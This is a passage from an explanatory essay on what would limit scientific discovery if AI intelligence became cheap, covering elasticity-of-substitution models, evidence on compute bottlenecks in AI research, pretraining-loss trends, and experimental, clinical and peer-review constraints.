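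Human reviewers would do better, but they are slow and often disagree. The NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers and found that a different committee would have rejected about half of those accepted. A paper's later success is a more meaningful measure, but it can take years to become clear, especially for novel work.

There is also some direct evidence that feedback matters. Jaffe and Sherburn tested the same model with and without a visible scoring method, and it did much worse without it. This fits the contrast between mathematics and the shadow evaluations, although their experiment concerns feedback during a task, not in training.

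Scarce feedback can't be the whole explanation, because people learn research judgement from very little feedback. A doctoral student may finish only three or four projects, and must wait months to find out how good each one is. But a good supervisor explains which fault is fatal and what to try instead, and that is much more informative than a grade. People may also learn more from each example than current models do.

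The most likely explanation combines the two. Poor judgement was the immediate cause of failure in the shadow evaluations, since the agents had the time, money and criticism they needed to change course. The lack of reliable verdicts on open-ended research plausibly explains why their judgement was poor. A perfect verifier can make up for some of this poor judgement, as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows, but Alpöge still found it useful to steer the search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

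To separate the explanations more clearly, researchers could give several agents the same open question and, on the second day, show half of them an expert's verdict that names the most important fault in their work. If those agents started again and wrote much better papers, they had mainly lacked accurate feedback, but if they just added more caveats, they had lacked the judgement to use it. Developers could then train a model on several hundred expertly graded projects in one field and test it in another, to see whether it had learned general research judgement or only the graders' preferences.

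## If intelligence were cheap, what would limit discovery?

AI agents may not lack research judgement for long. Developers could one day build agents that reason about experiments as well as the best scientists do, for a few dollars a project. Telescopes, laboratory animals and patients for clinical trials would still be about as scarce as they are now. How much discovery sped up would depend on how far the extra reasoning could replace them.

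### Two inputs

Call the amount of intelligence that goes into research I and the amount of experimentation E, and set both to 1 today. Economists often use this formula for an output, here the rate of discovery Y, that depends on two inputs:

Y = (½I^r + ½E^r)^(1/r)

The exponent r determines the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. With an elasticity of 2, researchers use 2% more intelligence per experiment if intelligence becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments. With an elasticity of 0, they don't change the mix, because extra intelligence is useless without extra experiments. The table shows the rate of discovery when intelligence grows and experimentation stays at 1.

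| Intelligence multiplied by | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

An elasticity of 0.5 is like a two-year project that consists of a year of thinking followed by a year of experiments. Thinking ten times as fast shortens the project to 1.1 years, which makes it 1.8 times as fast. Even instant thinking would leave the year of experiments, so the project's speed can never more than double.

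The weights matter as well as the elasticity. If experiments took up only a tenth of the project's time, instant thinking would make the project ten times as fast. The formula uses equal weights for convenience, and nobody has measured the true weights for science as a whole. If both inputs grow tenfold, output also grows tenfold at any elasticity, so the dispute is about what happens when intelligence grows faster than the other input.

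### Marginal returns to intelligence

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more a field would achieve with a little more intelligence and everything else unchanged. By analogy, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots.

Amodei names five things that could hold science back even if intelligence were abundant. Cells and animals take time to grow. Some fields lack data, some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead, and laws and clinical trials slow the use of new ideas. The laws of physics make some things impossible.

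Even so, he expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, because he thinks intelligence will make it possible to get around many of these limits over time. In the two-input model, that tenfold speed-up would require 100 times as much intelligence at an elasticity of 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of intelligence would be enough unless experiments had a weight of less than a tenth.

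Amodei argues that scientists could have made some great discoveries much sooner. Biologists first saw the bacterial DNA sequences known as CRISPR in the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn them into a tool for editing genes. A lack of insight probably explains only part of that delay. Biologists worked out what the sequences were for by comparing them with the genomes of viruses, and few of those genomes were available in the 1980s.

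The economist Benjamin Jones puts more weight on the parts of research that AI can't do. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), he treats research as a set of tasks, some of which can become bottlenecks. In a simple version of this idea, AI does a share s of the work m times as fast and the rest continues at its old speed, so the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/m)

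An AI system that does 80% of a project's work 1,000 times as fast speeds up the whole project about fivefold. A system that does 95% of the work only ten times as fast speeds it up nearly sevenfold. Extending AI to the remaining tasks can therefore matter more than making it better at the tasks it already does.

*Genius on Demand* (2025), by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, models where cheap genius would be most useful. In the model, routine workers apply existing knowledge, and geniuses create new knowledge, which costs more the further it is from what is already known. When AI supplies genius cheaply, human geniuses move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where they have the greatest advantage over AI.

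Testing capacity is central to an earlier model by Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl (2024). AI ranks a huge number of candidates, such as possible drug molecules, and scientists test them in that order. A better ranking shortens the search, but the three economists conclude that much of the gain may be lost without investment in testing too.

### Why research has needed more and more people

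Even before AI, science needed more and more brainpower to keep up its pace. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured research productivity in several fields by dividing the rate of progress by the research effort behind it. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, they found that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so research effort must double in that time to keep the economy growing at the same rate.

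At that pace, a single tenfold increase in effective research effort would offset about 43 years of decline. If intelligence alone increased tenfold, it would offset about 11 years at an elasticity of 0.5 and 27 years at an elasticity of 2. Some of the measured decline comes from counting progress in percentages. Researchers who add the same amount every year look less productive each year, because each addition is a smaller percentage of what came before.

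Scientists have more to learn before they can contribute, which may partly explain the decline. Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge in a 2009 study, which found that American inventors were becoming more specialised, working in larger teams, and getting older at their first invention by about 0.6 years per decade. Longer training leaves scientists fewer years for research, and they find it harder to connect distant fields when their training is narrower.

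AI could relieve much of this burden, because developers can train a model once and then run thousands of copies, whereas every new scientist has to spend decades learning. But some of what scientists know isn't in any textbook. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, gives the example of the skill needed to grow a line of cells. Scientists have begun to write such know-how into instruction files for agents, but they can include only what they can put into words.

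Relieving the burden of knowledge would also help progress less if ideas have become harder to find for other reasons. A field's easiest discoveries may already have been made, or the next one may require a billion-dollar instrument.

### Computing power as a limit on AI research

AI companies are a good place to measure the elasticity, because their experiments run on computers and both researchers and computing time have a price. The elasticity also helps determine whether AI systems could keep accelerating AI research by themselves. Sceptics think this acceleration would soon stall for lack of the computing power to test all the new ideas.

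Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers in those years, so if the two can easily replace each other, companies should have used much more computing per researcher. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would mean that computing per researcher increases sixfold when wages double relative to the price of computing.

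They then tried a model in which researchers have to test ideas on systems nearly as large as the best existing ones. These systems grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing became cheaper. This model's estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

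The data are too weak to show which of these results is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the staff numbers don't separate researchers from other employees. Whitfill and Wu also had only one figure for research computing, from a news report that OpenAI's was a third of its training computing in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. Training computing therefore appears on both sides of the equation in the model with large experiments, so a close fit was almost guaranteed.

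Even the ratio for OpenAI is in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development computing power for experiments and 10% for final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three, although the two sources may define research differently. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't distort the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but outsiders can't tell whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive.

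Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more productive AI research becomes each time AI systems gain one point on an index of capabilities, an approach that doesn't require knowing the elasticity. They calculate that the increase must be at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. A rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and the figure seems to be rising. They also warn that progress could speed up only temporarily, with AI quickly improving the parts of the work that are easy to check until the other parts limit further progress.

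Newer evidence comes from an investigation of Anthropic that METR published in November 2026. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that Anthropic's progress had sped up roughly twofold, although growth in computing power for training had not sped up. METR guessed that AI caused most of the faster progress. Davidson concludes that the most extreme version of the sceptics' view, in which extra research labour barely helps, looks wrong. The evidence does not rule out more moderate versions, such as one in which computing power limits the speed-up to several times today's pace.

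Twofold is also the largest speed-up possible in the two-input model with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights. If AI caused all of the speed-up and computing power for experiments didn't grow unusually fast, then either the elasticity in AI research is above 0.5 or experiments have less than half the weight. METR thinks other factors contributed in late 2025, but the public report doesn't give the details.

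Coding seems to have sped up far more than research as a whole. METR's *Notes* mention that Anthropic's contributors now merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. In the formula for tasks, an eightfold gain in coding would double the overall pace of research if coding had originally taken 57% of the time and nothing else had changed. The real gain in coding is probably smaller, since more code doesn't always mean more useful work. Still, we would expect coding to speed up more than research overall if other tasks are becoming the constraint.

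Some improvements may also be impossible to find without bigger computers. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson discusses training methods that greatly help large models but barely help small ones. Researchers who could run only small experiments would discard such a method. Davidson guesses that this slows progress only slightly, but says companies would have to publish more data for anyone to be sure.

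### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

The most striking recent evidence of faster AI research concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers measure success by the loss, or log-perplexity:

L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first piece of text that actually came next, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Better predictions give a lower loss. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code that the company had kept out of training.

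Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss of 13 models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. With the loss in natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gives to the correct next piece of text used to rise by 2% a year and now rises by 17%. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

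If AI-assisted research caused the change, that would be evidence against the idea that experiments already limit AI research. But the commenter gw argues for another plausible cause in *gw's Shortform* (2026), which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this account.

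Such a backlog would greatly exaggerate the acceleration. If the fall in the nine months after February 2026 is spread over those months and the two years before them, the rate is about 0.06 a year, less than three times the old rate. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of METR's work.

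A lower loss doesn't directly lead to better research either. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Loss changed suddenly in early 2026, but broad capability indexes show no matching change. METR's tentative explanation, according to Techkoll, is that models also differ in how well they use extra text to work through a problem, so benchmark scores can rise while loss hardly changes, and loss can improve while scores hardly change.

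The main problem with the elasticity is that intelligence wasn't the only input that grew. OpenAI probably used more computing power and better data too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The gain from data is partly a return to intelligence, because people had to work out how to collect and filter it, but the text had to exist first. The loss figures show that AI research can speed up sharply, but not how much of the speed-up would have happened with the same chips and data.

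### What scientists say is holding them back

Most sciences don't run their experiments on computers. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, draws on 15 million Gemini interactions and a survey of more than 600 scientists. Respondents said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. That is about a sixth of a 40-hour week.

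Checking AI's work takes up some of the time that AI saves. Gamble reports that 88% of the scientists spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking, and nearly half spent more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours but spends a quarter of them checking saves about five hours overall.

Of the respondents, 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, which suggests that testing is now in shorter supply than ideas. And 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years. But the laboratory wasn't the main constraint for most respondents. Only about a quarter said that physical experiments or data collection held them back, though the share rose to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

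A backlog can also grow because the added hypotheses aren't worth testing. Codreanu told Gamble that the study didn't measure the hypotheses' quality, though he suspects many are worth considering. About half of the scientists said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, so some of the new hypotheses may be minor variations on what people already know.

Scientists so far use AI mainly for desk work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed messages from 1,819 academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. Of the survey respondents, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But people who sign up for such a plan are likely to be optimistic about AI, and their expectations are weaker evidence than measured gains.

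### Waiting for cells, patients and reviewers

In biology, it can take a very long time to find out whether an idea is right. Google DeepMind describes how José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how some drug-resistant bacteria spread genes between species. When Penadés described the problem to the company's Co-Scientist system, it gave five possible explanations within two days and ranked the team's own, still unpublished, first. Penadés thought having the idea at the start would have saved years. But his team would still have had to show that this explanation was right and the other four were wrong.

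Design can be a very small part of the time it takes to develop a vaccine, as it was for the first Covid-19 vaccines. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna and its partners at the National Institutes of Health settled on the design of their vaccine two days later. American regulators authorised it that December. An AI system that produced the design instantly would have saved two days, less than 1% of the time from sequence to authorisation. But the design was quick only because researchers had spent years studying related viruses, and more intelligence might have shortened that earlier work.

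Eleven months was also far less than a new vaccine normally takes. Governments paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked, companies ran stages of testing in parallel, and regulators reviewed data as it came in. Much of the usual delay therefore comes from money and procedures, which people can change, rather than from the biology.

Results in biology are also noisy. Suppose a drug lowers the yearly death rate from a disease from 10% to 8%. A trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Better analysis of a trial with 100 patients would not settle the question, because the data don't contain enough information.

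Robots can run some experiments around the clock, and Google DeepMind lists itself, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences among the companies investing in automated laboratories. But these laboratories are expensive and suit only some fields, and cells grow no faster in them. Many scientists also struggle to get enough time on shared equipment, and having more ideas to test could make the queues longer.

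Peer review has the same problem. If a journal's reviewers can handle 100 papers a month and submissions rise from 90 to 110, the backlog grows by ten papers every month until the journal adds reviewers or rejects papers unread. Scientists already use AI to write more papers and grant applications, and good writing is no longer a reliable sign of a good project. The UK's Medical Research Council has brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants. AI could help reviewers find errors, but many journals and funders forbid them to use it.

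Mathematicians can check formal proofs by computer, but discovery is still limited by the need for people to understand them. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind expects "proof indigestion", with AI producing breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

### Fewer and better experiments

All these limits look weaker if researchers can change how they experiment. Whitfill and Wu point out that researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power by designing and choosing their experiments more carefully. The AutoScientists agents and Claude Opus 5.5 in the TasteVal tests both needed fewer experiments or less computing time as a result of such choices, but only in AI research, where feedback is quick.

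The examples from biology are less conclusive. Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two candidates himself and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs worked, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. If exactly two of the five drugs were effective, a random split would put both among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time.

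A simple search problem shows how far good design can reduce the number of tests. Suppose one of 1,000 genes causes an effect. Finding it by switching off genes one at a time in random order takes about 500 tests on average. A scientist who can switch off any group of genes at once can rule out half of the remaining genes with each test, so ten tests are enough. No amount of intelligence can reduce the average much below ten, because a yes-or-no result can at best halve the possibilities. If each result has a one in four chance of being wrong, even the best strategy needs about 53 tests to identify the gene with near certainty.

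Existing knowledge can lower that minimum. If earlier papers rule out all but eight of the genes, three reliable tests are enough, and an AI system that has read every relevant paper might notice this when a person would not. The elasticity of substitution is therefore unlikely to be fixed. Intelligence can replace many experiments while people choose them poorly or overlook published results, but very few once every experiment is as informative as possible.

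In the two-input model, even a modest improvement in experiments changes the result. With an elasticity of 0.5, ten times as much intelligence raises the rate of discovery to 1.8 times its original level. If the added intelligence also makes each experiment worth three of the old ones, the rate rises to 4.6 times the original, slightly more than with an elasticity of 2 and unimproved experiments.

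Better patient selection can improve a clinical trial by that much. If researchers could find people in whom the drug lowers the yearly death rate from 10% to 6%, the trial would need about 720 patients per group instead of 3,200. They would have to identify those people from earlier data, so the reduction depends on what others have already measured.

Simulation can also replace experiments where scientists know the underlying equations or have enough data to train a model, as AlphaFold's developers did. It is least reliable for systems nobody has measured, which are often the ones where a breakthrough is possible. For those systems, intelligence may be most useful for designing faster or more precise instruments. In the search for the gene, a test that took a day instead of a month would cut the time from ten months to ten days, although the scientist would still need ten tests.
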